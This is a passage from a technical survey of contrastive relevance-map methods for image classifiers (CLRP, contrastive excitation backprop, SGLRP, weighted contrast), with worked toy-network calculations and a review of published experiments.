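The test has the same weakness as SSIM, because two maps of pure noise would share about 5 percent of their top pixels and pass easily. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet even though some of its maps in the published examples are identical or blank. The test also counts all overlap as a fault, even when it is correct. The second most probable class is often closely related to the first, as American chameleon is to green lizard, and the network may well find evidence for both in the same patch of skin.

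Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. On ConvNeXt, the mean drop was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, but the difference was not significant. On VGG, CASE was one of only two methods to pass the overlap test, but its drop of 0.132 was smaller than those of LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147), which both failed the test.

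## Subtracting the map of another class

When the maps for two classes are nearly the same, subtracting one from the other should remove what they share and leave what is specific to one class. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2016) used this idea two years before CLRP to locate a particular object in a crowded photograph with an image classifier.

### Contrastive excitation backprop

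Excitation backprop distributes relevance by the z-plus rule but treats it as a probability. A random walker starts at the output unit for elephant and moves down one layer at a time, choosing the next unit with a probability proportional to its positive contribution to the current unit. A unit's relevance is the probability that the walker visits it.

For the second map, Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary output unit for "not elephant". Its weights are those of the elephant unit with the signs reversed. A walker from elephant can only step to units with positive weights for elephant, and a walker from "not elephant" only to units with negative ones. Further down, both walkers follow the same probabilities. If $P_0$ is the starting distribution, $P_k$ the matrix of probabilities for the $k$-th step down and $\bar{P}_1$ the first step with the signs reversed, the difference between the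 two maps is

$$C - \bar{C} = P_0 \,(P_1 - \bar{P}_1)\, P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

The subtraction can therefore take place just below the top layer, and a single backward pass propagates the difference through the lower layers. The last step sets negative values to zero.

The calculation compares the evidence for elephant with the evidence against it, and the weights of other classes' output units, such as zebra's, don't affect the result. This made sense for the classifiers in the experiments, whose output layers Zhang and colleagues retrained for photographs with several labels. Such a classifier usually gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, with a threshold at zero, so reversing the sign of the elephant logit gives a score for "not elephant", which it doesn't in a softmax classifier.

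The main test was the pointing game, on three convolutional networks and two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC07 and MS COCO. In a difficult subset of the images, the target object covers less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class is also present. On this subset, the subtraction raised the hit rate by 9 to 12 percentage points for every network and collection. With GoogLeNet on VOC07, the hit rate rose from 60.4 to 72.3 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for LRP and 42.6 percent for always pointing at the centre of the image.

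Subtraction works only if the two maps are on the same scale. When Zhang and colleagues removed the division that makes each unit's probabilities add up to 1, the score fell from 72.3 percent to 41.6 percent. Rescaling the two finished maps to equal totals before subtracting them raised it only to 58.1 percent, still below the score without subtraction.

The contrast made results worse in another experiment, where the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph. Boxes derived from ordinary excitation maps were wrong 38.7 percent of the time, and boxes from contrastive maps 57.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that a contrastive map usually keeps only the most distinctive part of an object. This is fine for explaining a choice between classes, but it makes the map a poor guide to where the object ends.

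### From excitation backprop to CLRP

Gu and colleagues carried the subtraction over to LRP and down to the pixels. CLRP first makes the ordinary map $R$, starting from the target's logit $S$. It then makes a second map, $R_{dual}$, starting with the same amount $S$ from an opposite concept such as "non-zebra", and combines the two:

$$R_{CLRP} = \max(0,\; R - R_{dual})$$

CLRP1 builds the opposite concept by dividing $S$ equally among all the classes except the target. CLRP2 instead reverses the signs of the target's last-layer weights, as in contrastive excitation backprop.

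Both maps start with a total relevance of $S$, and conservation keeps that total in every layer, so the maps are on the same scale and can be subtracted directly. Gu and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that first have to normalise each map, since a single noisy pixel can determine the maximum. Because the totals are equal, the difference sums to zero before clipping, with positive relevance on some pixels balanced by an equal amount of negative relevance on others.

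*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* uses the abbreviation "CLRP" for an unrelated method, in which pixels compete for selection.

### CLRP in the small network

Gu and colleagues give no numerical example, so the numbers below come from applying their definitions to the small network used earlier, with input (2, 1, 1), class A as the target and the z-plus rule.

The ordinary map for A is (4.5, 3, 1.5). For the second map, CLRP1 divides the 9 points of logit A equally, so B and C each start with 4.5. B draws equally on the two hidden units and sends 2.25 to each, while C sends all its 4.5 to $h_2$. The hidden units then hold 2.25 and 6.75. Since $h_1$ sends half of its relevance to $x_1$ and half to $x_2$, and $h_2$ sends half to $x_1$ and half to $x_3$, the second map is (4.5, 1.125, 3.375). The subtraction gives

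$$(4.5,\; 3,\; 1.5) - (4.5,\; 1.125,\; 3.375) = (0,\; 1.875,\; -1.875)$$

and clipping leaves (0, 1.875, 0). A single backward pass that starts with 9 at A and −4.5 at both B and C gives the same difference, because the fractions in each layer don't depend on the starting class. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write CLRP1 in this form.

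The table compares this result with contrasts against one class at a time and with a plain subtraction in which B starts from its own logit of 6.

| Comparison | Starting relevance of A, B and C | Map before clipping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLRP1, A against B and C | 9, −4.5, −4.5 | (0, 1.875, −1.875) | 0 |
| Equal totals, A against B | 9, −9, 0 | (0, 0.75, −0.75) | 0 |
| Equal totals, A against C | 9, 0, −9 | (0, 3, −3) | 0 |
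| Own logits, A against B | 9, −6, 0 | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 3 |

Input $x_1$ gets zero relevance in the first three rows, even though removing it cuts the lead of A over B from 3 to 1, as much as removing $x_2$ does. It cancels out because both hidden units send it half of their relevance, so it receives half of the total for either class. CLRP compares the share of each class's score that comes from each input, so an input that contributes the same share to both classes gets zero relevance, even if it adds more points to one of them.

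The last row avoids this. Its values add up to the logit difference of 3, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie, as they should. With LRP-0 instead of z-plus, plain subtraction gives (2, 2, −1), the amounts by which the lead shrinks when each input is removed. Scaling the LRP-0 maps to equal totals still gives $x_1$ a value of zero, so the scaling causes this, not the z-plus rule.

Clipping also loses information. Input $x_3$ counts against A in the comparison with B, but the clipped map gives it the same value as an input with no effect.

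CLRP2 gives no result for class A. Both of A's last-layer weights are positive, so reversing their signs leaves no positive contributions, and z-plus would divide by zero. Contrastive excitation backprop defines the fractions as zero in this case, so the second map is blank and subtracting it leaves the ordinary map unchanged.

An edit to the weights that leaves every prediction the same can change this. Subtracting $2h_2$ from all three logits turns A into $2h_1 - h_2$, and the logits from 9, 6 and 3 into 3, 0 and −3. The differences between the logits stay the same for every input, and so do the probabilities. But A now has a negative weight, and CLRP2 gives (0, 1.5, −1.5) before clipping. Whether "non-A" exists, and which hidden units belong to it, therefore depends on a feature of the weights that doesn't affect the choice of class. Wang and Wang raise this objection against ordinary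 maps, and it also applies to CLRP2.

CLRP1 has a similar weakness when the target's logit is negative. Suppose each of the three classes has a bias of −10. The logits become −1, −4 and −7, and A still has a probability of 0.95. LRP now starts from −1. If it ignores biases as it propagates relevance back to the inputs, as in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, every sign in the calculation flips, and clipping keeps $x_3$, the one input that counts against A. The class that a network predicts usually has a positive logit, so this problem is more likely with an improbable target.

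### The original experiments

The first evidence for CLRP was visual. On the photographs of zebras and elephants where LRP had failed, both versions of CLRP highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained. Gu and colleagues report the same result for many photographs containing several objects, although the maps were not meaningful for every class.

They then ran two tests on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They could test this many because they had written an LRP program for graphics processors that took 0.18 seconds per map on VGG16, compared with 30 seconds for the existing program.

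The first test was a harder version of the pointing game. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores surprisingly well on ImageNet, so Gu and colleagues looked at more than the map's highest point. They kept the strongest pixels that together held a set percentage of the map's total relevance, and counted a hit if those pixels lay inside the object's bounding box. Both versions of CLRP beat LRP at every percentage on AlexNet and VGG16.

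Part of this gain may come from removing weak background relevance, which doesn't require contrast with another class. A z-plus map spreads small positive values over the background, and these values lower its score on a test that counts a large share of the relevance. Subtracting almost any smooth map and clipping at zero would remove many of them. The experiment lacked a fair control, which would subtract the same amount from every pixel of the LRP map. *When Explanations Lie* adds that ImageNet photographs mostly contain objects of only one class, which is one reason researchers were slow to notice that the maps ignored the class.

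In the second test, Gu and colleagues found the most relevant pixel for the correct class, replaced the 9 by 9 patch around it with average values, and recorded how far the activation of that class fell.

| Method | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
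| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

CLRP improved on LRP by at least a quarter on AlexNet and by 4 to 5 percent on VGG16. The patch covers less than 0.2 percent of the image, so the test does not evaluate the rest of the map.

This test is also weak evidence about contrast, because it tracked only the target's activation. Guided backpropagation scored best on VGG16, even though Gu and colleagues themselves describe it as unable to discriminate between classes.

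In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Gu and colleagues returned to the toyshop photograph and the eight hidden units that LRP could not tell apart. They used CLRP2 to find the most relevant patch for each unit, covered that patch, and measured the change in all eight units. CLRP1 wasn't suitable because the other units in a hidden layer don't form an opposite concept as the other classes do. The unit whose patch was covered often had the largest drop, so the differences between the maps matched real differences between the units. But two of the eight units had the same patch, and many other active units also shared their maps. The published results cover one photograph, with no score over a larger set.

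### Later tests by other groups

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG16, but besides the correct class they also explained the class with the second-highest probability and measured that probability. This second class is often a less prominent object in the same photograph. Covering the spot that LRP ranked highest made the second class more probable, presumably because LRP had highlighted the main object, and covering that object raises the probability of other classes. CLRP did better than Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. This is better evidence for CLRP than the original test, since a method that always highlights the main object would fail the new one. Iwana and colleagues also had no incentive to favor CLRP, because they were proposing a replacement for it.

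They also criticise the equal split in CLRP1. In their three-class example, a hidden unit strongly supports the target, but the penalties from the two other classes cancel all its relevance, and the relevance ends up on an input that should receive none.

*Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2020) tested LRP and CLRP on VGG-19 by masking pixels from least to most relevant and measuring how well the network kept its accuracy. For explanations of the predicted class, LRP scored 26.8 and CLRP 29.8, where higher is better. For explanations of the correct class, LRP stayed at 26.8 and CLRP rose to 31.6, which again suggests that CLRP responds to the class and LRP does not.

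CLRP maps outlined objects much less accurately than LRP maps on ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, classifying 53.3 percent of pixels correctly as object or background, against 74.9 percent for LRP. On PASCAL VOC 2012, CLRP did better, with 72.8 percent against 66.6 for LRP. Gur and colleagues found that CLRP separated the classes but emphasised edges in the image. The comparison isn't quite even, because they counted every positive pixel of a CLRP map as object but only the above-average pixels of an LRP map.

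Their formula for CLRP also differs from the original. Each of the other classes starts from its own logit, and the second map is rescaled to match the target's total. In the small network this gives (0, 1.5, −1.5), close to the original result. In a large network, positive and negative logits could nearly cancel, and the rescaling would multiply the second map by a very large factor. Scores for "CLRP" in different papers may therefore come from different calculations.

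Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) report the most damaging results in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. They used VGG-16 with batch normalisation, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs to test faithfulness and 500 to test location.

| Measure | LRP | CLRP | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevance inside the object's box | 0.484 | 0.595 | CLRP |
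| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.553 | 0.567 | CLRP |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.192 | LRP |
| Average drop when only the top half of pixels stays sharp (percent) | 25.5 | 30.6 | LRP |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that CLRP clears the background but also deletes important parts of the target, sometimes the whole object.

This is probably because the difference sums to zero. In a photograph of one animal against a plain background, nearly all the relevance in both maps falls on the animal. The negative half of the difference must then fall there too, so parts of the animal appear to count against its own class. Iwana and colleagues also found that CLRP works poorly when the object fills the image.

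When fewer than half of the pixels had positive relevance, Qiu and colleagues kept only those, so CLRP's average drop in the last row may have been measured with less of the photograph visible. The deletion test doesn't have this problem, and CLRP's score on it was nearly twice as bad. Both tests measured the target's softmax probability, which should suit a contrastive map. Qiu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but it competed with LRP as much as with CLRP.

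### Similar classes and named rivals

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CLRP still gives similar maps for similar classes, and leave this problem to future work. For CLRP1, a short calculation explains it. Let $M_c$ be the map that LRP produces when it starts with the amount $S$ at class $c$, and let $\bar{M}$ be the average of these maps over all $N$ classes, including the target $t$. Then the difference before clipping is

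$$M_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq t} M_c = \frac{N}{N-1}\,\left(M_t - \bar{M}\right)$$

With 1,000 classes the factor in front is 1.001, so "non-zebra" is practically the average class. The target's closest rival contributes one part in 999 to the second map, the same as a teapot. Two similar seabirds differ from the average of all these classes in much the same way, so their maps will show the same bird. If their logits are equal, the two CLRP1 maps differ before clipping by 1.001 times as much as the ordinary maps do. CLRP1 can make a small difference visible by removing what all the classes share, but it hardly increases the difference between two particular classes.

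A variant for object detectors also compares the target with an average but may treat the scale differently. *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* (Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a network that both labels objects and draws boxes around them. A survey, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), describes the method as subtracting the average relevance of all other classes from the target's relevance, with special rules for the layers that place the boxes. If every class starts from its own logit, the small network gives (2.25, 2.25, 0) for A. These values sum to 4.5, the difference between logit A and the average of the other two, and $x_1$ keeps its relevance. The average still gives the nearest rival no more weight than any other class.

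*Explainable Face Recognition* (2020) applies contrastive excitation backprop to a network that judges whether two photographs show the same person. The method explains why a face matches one photograph and not a photograph of someone else, chosen by the user. The contrastive maps were unstable and noisy, so a truncated version keeps contrastive values only where the ordinary excitation map is strong. Noise is a risk when the two maps are almost equal. In the earlier example with three added mixing layers, the two starting points gave $x_2$ shares of 0.252 and 0.248. Subtraction leaves 0.004, and a heatmap that scales its largest value to full brightness will show that difference as brightly as if it were the whole score.

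## Weighting the other classes by their probability

CLRP1 penalises all the other classes equally, however improbable they are. Wang and Wang instead weight each of these classes by its probability. They also show that, for many methods, the result is the same up to a scale factor as the map for the target's probability rather than its logit.

### What a logit leaves open

They argue for contrast on the grounds that a network's predictions don't determine its logits, as the zebra's leg weights illustrated earlier. In the small network, adding $10x_3$ to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the LRP-0 map for A from (6, 3, 0) to (6, 3, 10). The third input, which had no relevance before, now has more than half of the total.

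Srinivas and Fleuret had already pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that the added term can be any function of the input, and concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG-19 by summing the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps of the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

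Lerma and Lucas expect LRP to have the same weakness, and the example above confirms it for LRP-0. But they deliberately altered the network, and ordinary training does little to create a large shared term in the last layer. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target value, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' last-layer weights at its small random starting value, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, reduces it further. Evidence shared by a few similar classes, such as two seabirds, doesn't disappear in this way, so it is the more realistic reason for contrast.

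### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Let $R^c$ be the map that LRP makes from the logit of class $c$. All three contrasts that Wang and Wang compare subtract an average of the other classes' maps from the target's:

$$R^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s R^s, \qquad \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s = 1$$

Mean contrast gives each of the $N-1$ other classes the weight $1/(N-1)$. Max contrast gives the whole weight to the class with the highest logit among them. Weighted contrast uses a softmax that leaves out the target:

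$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

Because the weights add up to 1, any term common to all the logits cancels. Wang and Wang cite CLRP as a mean contrast, but its maps don't have this property, because CLRP scales the target's map and the second map to equal totals. With LRP-0, adding $10x_3$ to every logit changes the CLRP1 map for A from (0, 3.75, −3.75) to about (2.16, 3.14, −5.30) before clipping.

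The table gives the three contrasts for A and B in the original small network, again with LRP-0.

| Contrast | Weights of B and C | Map for A | Weights of A and C | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5, 0.5 | (3, 3, −1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Max | 1, 0 | (2, 2, −1) | 1, 0 | (−2, −2, 1) |
| Weighted | 0.953, 0.047 | (2.09, 2.09, −1.05) | 0.998, 0.002 | (−1.99, −1.99, 1.00) |

The maps for A have the same proportions because A's lead over either class comes entirely from $h_1$. The choice of contrast matters for B. Its logit is always halfway between the other two, so the mean contrast is blank even though B's logit is clearly lower than A's. The max and weighted contrasts both attribute B's lower logit to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

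Max contrast is unstable when the two highest-scoring other classes have nearly equal logits, because a tiny change in the image can swap their order and change which class's map the method subtracts. Weighted contrast changes smoothly, since each of the two classes keeps about half the weight.

Wang and Wang also appeal to consistency with two-class networks. Such a classifier can have one output with a threshold at zero, or two outputs with a softmax. Wang and Wang prove that, under gradient descent, the weights of the single output correspond to the difference between the weights of the two outputs. An ordinary map of the single output is therefore already contrastive, while explaining the same decision with two outputs requires a subtraction.

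### Explaining the probability

The link between weighted contrast and the probability comes from the derivative of the softmax, which Lerma and Lucas derive in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). Raising the target's own logit raises its probability at the rate $p_t(1 - p_t)$, and raising another logit $y_s$ lowers it at the rate $p_t p_s$. The gradient of the probability with respect to the input is therefore

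$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} p_t\, p_s\, \nabla y_s$$

The other classes share the remaining probability $1 - p_t$ in the proportions $\alpha_s$, so $p_s = (1-p_t)\,\alpha_s$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s\right)$$

The term in brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients. Multiplying both sides by the input extends the result to gradient times input, and so to LRP-0 in ReLU networks. A user can compute the weighted contrast with one backward pass from the probability, instead of making 1,000 maps and averaging 999 of them.

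For A, the probability is 0.950 and the factor is 0.047, so the map of the probability is about (0.099, 0.099, −0.049). These values sum to 0.148, not 0.950, so the map doesn't divide the probability among the inputs. Without the factor, the weighted contrast sums to 3.14, which is a weighted average of A's leads over B and C, with more weight on the lead over B.

As $p_t$ approaches 1, the factor approaches zero. With two classes and a target score 12 points above the other, it is about 0.000006. Heatmap software usually rescales the values, so a small factor doesn't change the picture. But if the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the target's part of the gradient becomes zero and the contrast is lost.

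The shrinking also affects comparisons of map size across inputs. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) adds a penalty on relevance maps when training networks to identify tumour types. It advises using logits, because maps of the probability shrink when the network is confident. With probability maps, the penalty would fall most heavily on samples with probabilities near 50 percent, which need a flexible model more than the easy samples do.

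The log odds avoid the problem:

$$\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = y_t - \log \sum_{s \neq t} e^{y_s}$$

The gradient of this quantity is the bracket above, with no factor in front. In *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues, who include developers of LRP, suggest explaining the log odds. They describe it as a soft minimum of the logit differences, meaning that it stays close to the target's smallest lead. For A it is 2.95, just under the lead of 3 over B. Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as another option, but its gradient still contains the factor $1 - p_t$, so it also vanishes for confident predictions. In their preliminary tests, the maps rarely looked different from maps of the probability.

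### Softmax-Gradient LRP

Iwana and colleagues had brought the softmax into LRP three years before Wang and Wang. Their method, Softmax-Gradient LRP (SGLRP), starts the backward pass with the derivatives of the target's probability:

$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_s = -p_t\, p_s \quad (s \neq t)$$

SGLRP then uses the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the bounded rule at the pixels, and sets negative values in the final map to zero. Dividing the starting values for A by their common factor gives 1 at A, −0.953 at B and −0.047 at C. The starting values in CLRP1 would be in the proportions 1, −0.5 and −0.5. In a photograph of a spider in its web, SGLRP therefore removes much more of the spider from the map for "spider web" than CLRP1 does.

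Wang and Wang object that SGLRP uses the softmax gradient only as the initial relevance, which they call insufficiently justified. They don't elaborate, but the small network shows one thing that is missing. Under LRP-0, a unit's relevance is its output times its gradient. Applied to the logits, this would make the starting relevance $y_s$ times the derivative, whereas SGLRP uses the derivative alone. The two starts give different maps, even with z-plus in both cases:

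| Starting relevance of A, B and C | Map before clipping |
|---|---|
| SGLRP: 1, −0.953, −0.047 | (0, 0.10, −0.10) |
| With the logits: 9, −5.72, −0.14 | (1.57, 1.57, 0) |

Like CLRP, SGLRP gives $x_1$ zero relevance because its starting values sum to zero. Including the logits gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal relevance again.

Including the logits in the starting values can cause a different error in a large network, where many classes have negative logits. Multiplying a rival class's penalty by a negative logit makes the penalty positive, and z-plus would then count evidence for that class as evidence for the target. SGLRP penalises every rival, whatever the sign of its logit. Its starting values may therefore be safer for z-plus, though they don't produce the weighted contrast between ordinary LRP maps.

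Iwana and colleagues tested each method by covering the spot it ranked highest with a patch. At every patch size, covering SGLRP's spot lowered the probability of the correct class more than covering LRP's or CLRP's, though Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP with patches of 5 pixels or larger. For the second most probable class, SGLRP beat all the other methods at every size. This fits its design, because in that case nearly all the penalty falls on the most probable class.

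SGLRP also located objects better than LRP and CLRP in the extended pointing game. It overtook Guided Grad-CAM in accuracy only when the test included at least 67 percent of the pixels with positive relevance.

Like CLRP, SGLRP did poorly when the object filled the picture. It also failed on small or minor targets, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert, because the penalties from more prominent objects outweighed the target's relevance.

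### Subtracting maps and subtracting weights

There are two ways to put the contrast at the top of the network, and they can produce different maps. One is to keep the classes as separate output units and start some of them with negative relevance, as SGLRP does. Wang and Wang prove that this gives the same result as subtracting the finished maps if the rule is linear, meaning that adding two sets of starting relevance adds their maps. Z-plus is linear as long as it divides each class's relevance by that class's own weights, because the forward pass fixes all the fractions used in the division.

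The other way is to subtract the classes' last-layer weights, which creates a single output unit for "A rather than D", and then to apply LRP to that unit. LRP-0 gives the same map either way, but z-plus may not. Suppose that the small network has a fourth class, $D = 2h_2$, with a logit of 6. The merged unit computes

$$A - D = 2h_1 - h_2$$

and outputs 3. Z-plus ignores the negative weight and sends all 3 points to $h_1$.

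| Method | Map for A rather than D |
|---|---|
| LRP-0, either way | (2, 5, −4) |
| Z-plus, finished maps subtracted | (1.5, 3, −1.5) |
| Z-plus, weights subtracted first | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |

Removing $x_3$ raises A's lead over D from 3 to 7, so $x_3$ counts against A. Subtracting the finished z-plus maps keeps the sign of this evidence but understates its size, while subtracting the weights before applying z-plus hides it completely. A description of "contrastive LRP with z-plus" therefore has to state where the subtraction happens.

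Wang and Wang's remark that LRP equals gradient times input in ReLU networks also needs to be restricted to LRP-0. Their result about the probability therefore covers LRP-0, but it does not show that a z-plus map explains the probability.

Grad-CAM normally ends by setting negative values to zero. This clipping also breaks linearity, so subtracting one clipped map from another no longer gives the correct result. Wang and Wang remove this step before they build the contrast.

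### Experiments with gradients and Grad-CAM

Wang and Wang did not use z-plus LRP in any of their main experiments. In the first, they used plain gradients from nine convolutional networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They nudged each pixel up or down according to the sign of its value in the map, for 1, 2 or 10 steps. Following the weighted gradient raised the target's probability and the accuracy more than following the ordinary, mean or max gradient. Changes in accuracy matched changes in the probability but not in the logit.

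This outcome was almost guaranteed. The weighted gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by a positive number, so it points in the direction that raises the probability fastest. For small enough steps, no other map could do better. The experiment confirms that explaining a logit and explaining a probability are different tasks, but it gives little evidence about which map better describes the decision.

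The second experiment altered larger areas. Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on five collections whose classes resemble one another, and made maps from its last convolutional layer for photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the pixels with positive values and recorded the relative probability of the two leading classes:

$$\bar p_1 = \frac{e^{y_1}}{e^{y_1} + e^{y_2}}, \qquad \bar p_2 = 1 - \bar p_1$$

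They then repeated the test, keeping only the negative pixels. If the map is good, the relative probability should rise in the first test and fall in the second. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM maps of the runner-up class.

| Collection | Before | Positive kept, ordinary | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, ordinary | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
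| FGVC (aircraft) | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food-101 | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flower-102 | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The ordinary maps failed half of the test on every collection, because keeping only the pixels they marked as counting against the runner-up raised the runner-up's relative probability. On the bird photographs, this raised it slightly more than keeping the pixels marked in its favour. The weighted maps passed both halves on every collection. The results followed the same pattern when Wang and Wang replaced the removed pixels with zeros or an average colour instead of blurring them.

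This is much better evidence than the first experiment, because blurring half a photograph is a large change and a gradient could easily have failed to predict its effect. However, the results for the two leading classes are not independent, because when two classes dominate, their weighted maps are nearly negatives of each other. On the bird photographs, keeping the winner's negative pixels left the winner with a relative probability of 0.248, and therefore the runner-up with 0.752. Keeping the runner-up's positive pixels, which are almost the same pixels, gave the runner-up 0.776.

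Wang and Wang also tested linear approximation, which multiplies each activation in a layer by its gradient and so matches LRP-0 stopped at that layer. On the bird photographs, keeping the positive pixels raised the runner-up class from 0.290 to 0.450 with the ordinary map and to 0.749 with the weighted one. These results are the closest to a test of weighted LRP, but the method stops well above the pixels and doesn't use a z-plus step.

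There is less evidence that weighted contrast beats the simpler contrasts. Outside the gradient experiment, Wang and Wang compare them only on Grad-CAM maps of four bird photographs. Maps with mean contrast looked almost the same as maps with no contrast, as expected if the last-layer weights average close to zero. Max contrast gave the two most probable classes exactly opposite maps and ignored the third. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the most probable class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. Only the weighted maps showed that it supported the cowbird more.

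### The reproducibility review

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They found an error in the published formula for limiting the pixel changes and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual limit had been 0.003, three times the published one. After these corrections, the gradient experiment gave similar results. The weighted and max gradients raised the probability and the accuracy, while the ordinary and mean gradients raised the logit.

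The result of the blurring experiment also held when Eriksson and colleagues made sure that both methods altered the same number of pixels, which removed a possible advantage for maps with larger negative areas. On the bird photographs, keeping the positive pixels raised the runner-up from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted version. With XGradCAM, which weights the channels differently, the corresponding figures were 0.504 and 0.785.

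Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Their ordinary Grad-CAM maps had far larger negative areas than positive ones, the opposite of what Wang and Wang had reported. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its process in enough detail to check. They also had to adjust the method for FullGrad, a gradient method that counts the biases as well, because the maps were negative everywhere until they normalised them.

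They mainly object that every measurement tracked the probability, so a map of the probability was always likely to beat a map of the logit. They add that researchers had often started from the probability before, and they credit Wang and Wang with showing that this amounts to a weighted contrast. The main objection is fair for the gradient experiment but weaker for the blurring experiment, because a user who asks why the network chose one class over another is asking about the quantity that the experiment measured.

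Other work disagrees on whether to explain the logit or the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger in a network so that the pixels behind its answer are known. It chooses probabilities for Grad-CAM and its relatives, and logits for methods that use gradients directly or average them along a path. Lerma and Lucas instead recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because of the vanishing gradient, and probabilities for the path methods. Newer propagation methods still often explain the logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does so and acknowledges that its method misses parts of a language model that suppress an answer.

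### Confident predictions

Wang and Wang ran their blurring test only on photographs where a second class was also fairly probable. Eriksson and colleagues repeated it on bird photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1. The top class started with a relative probability of 0.985, which left almost no room for improvement when the positive pixels were kept. It ended at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Keeping the negative pixels lowered it to 0.442 with the ordinary map and 0.351 with the weighted one, so the weighted map was still better, but by less than in Wang and Wang's test.

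Eriksson and colleagues also saw no difference between the two kinds of map on such photographs. They suggest that the other classes' maps largely cancel in the weighted average, and that a class with a high logit tends to have a map with larger values, about three to four times larger for a dominant class, so subtracting the average changes little.

The contrast fades only when the small remaining probability is spread over many unrelated classes, whose maps average out to almost zero. If one class holds most of that remainder, it still gets most of the weight. High confidence alone doesn't make the contrast fade. Adding 10 to logit A in the small network raises A's probability above 0.99999, but the weights of B and C stay at 0.953 and 0.047, and the weighted contrast stays the same.

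Suppose that a network mislabels an albatross as a fulmar with a probability of 0.99. The weighted map for albatross then subtracts almost exactly the fulmar map, and shows which parts of the photograph led the network to score fulmar above albatross. In a less confident example from Wang and Wang, blurring the pixels that counted against albatross in the weighted map raised its probability from 0.221 to 0.835, whereas blurring those that counted against it in the ordinary map lowered the probability.

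## Relevance propagation in transformers

The networks discussed so far multiply their inputs by weights fixed during training. A transformer also computes weights from the input and multiplies them by other numbers computed from the same input. LRP needs new rules for these products, whether it explains one logit or the difference between two. The two best-known sets of rules, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, differ in how much relevance they assign to the computed weights.

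A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Attention layers pass information between the tokens. From each vector, such a layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each with its own trained weights. To update token $j$, it compares the query of $j$ with the key of every token $i$ and uses the results to average the values:

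$$Z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{Z_{ji'}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the attention scores $Z_{ji}$ into attention weights $A_{ji}$, which are positive and add up to 1.

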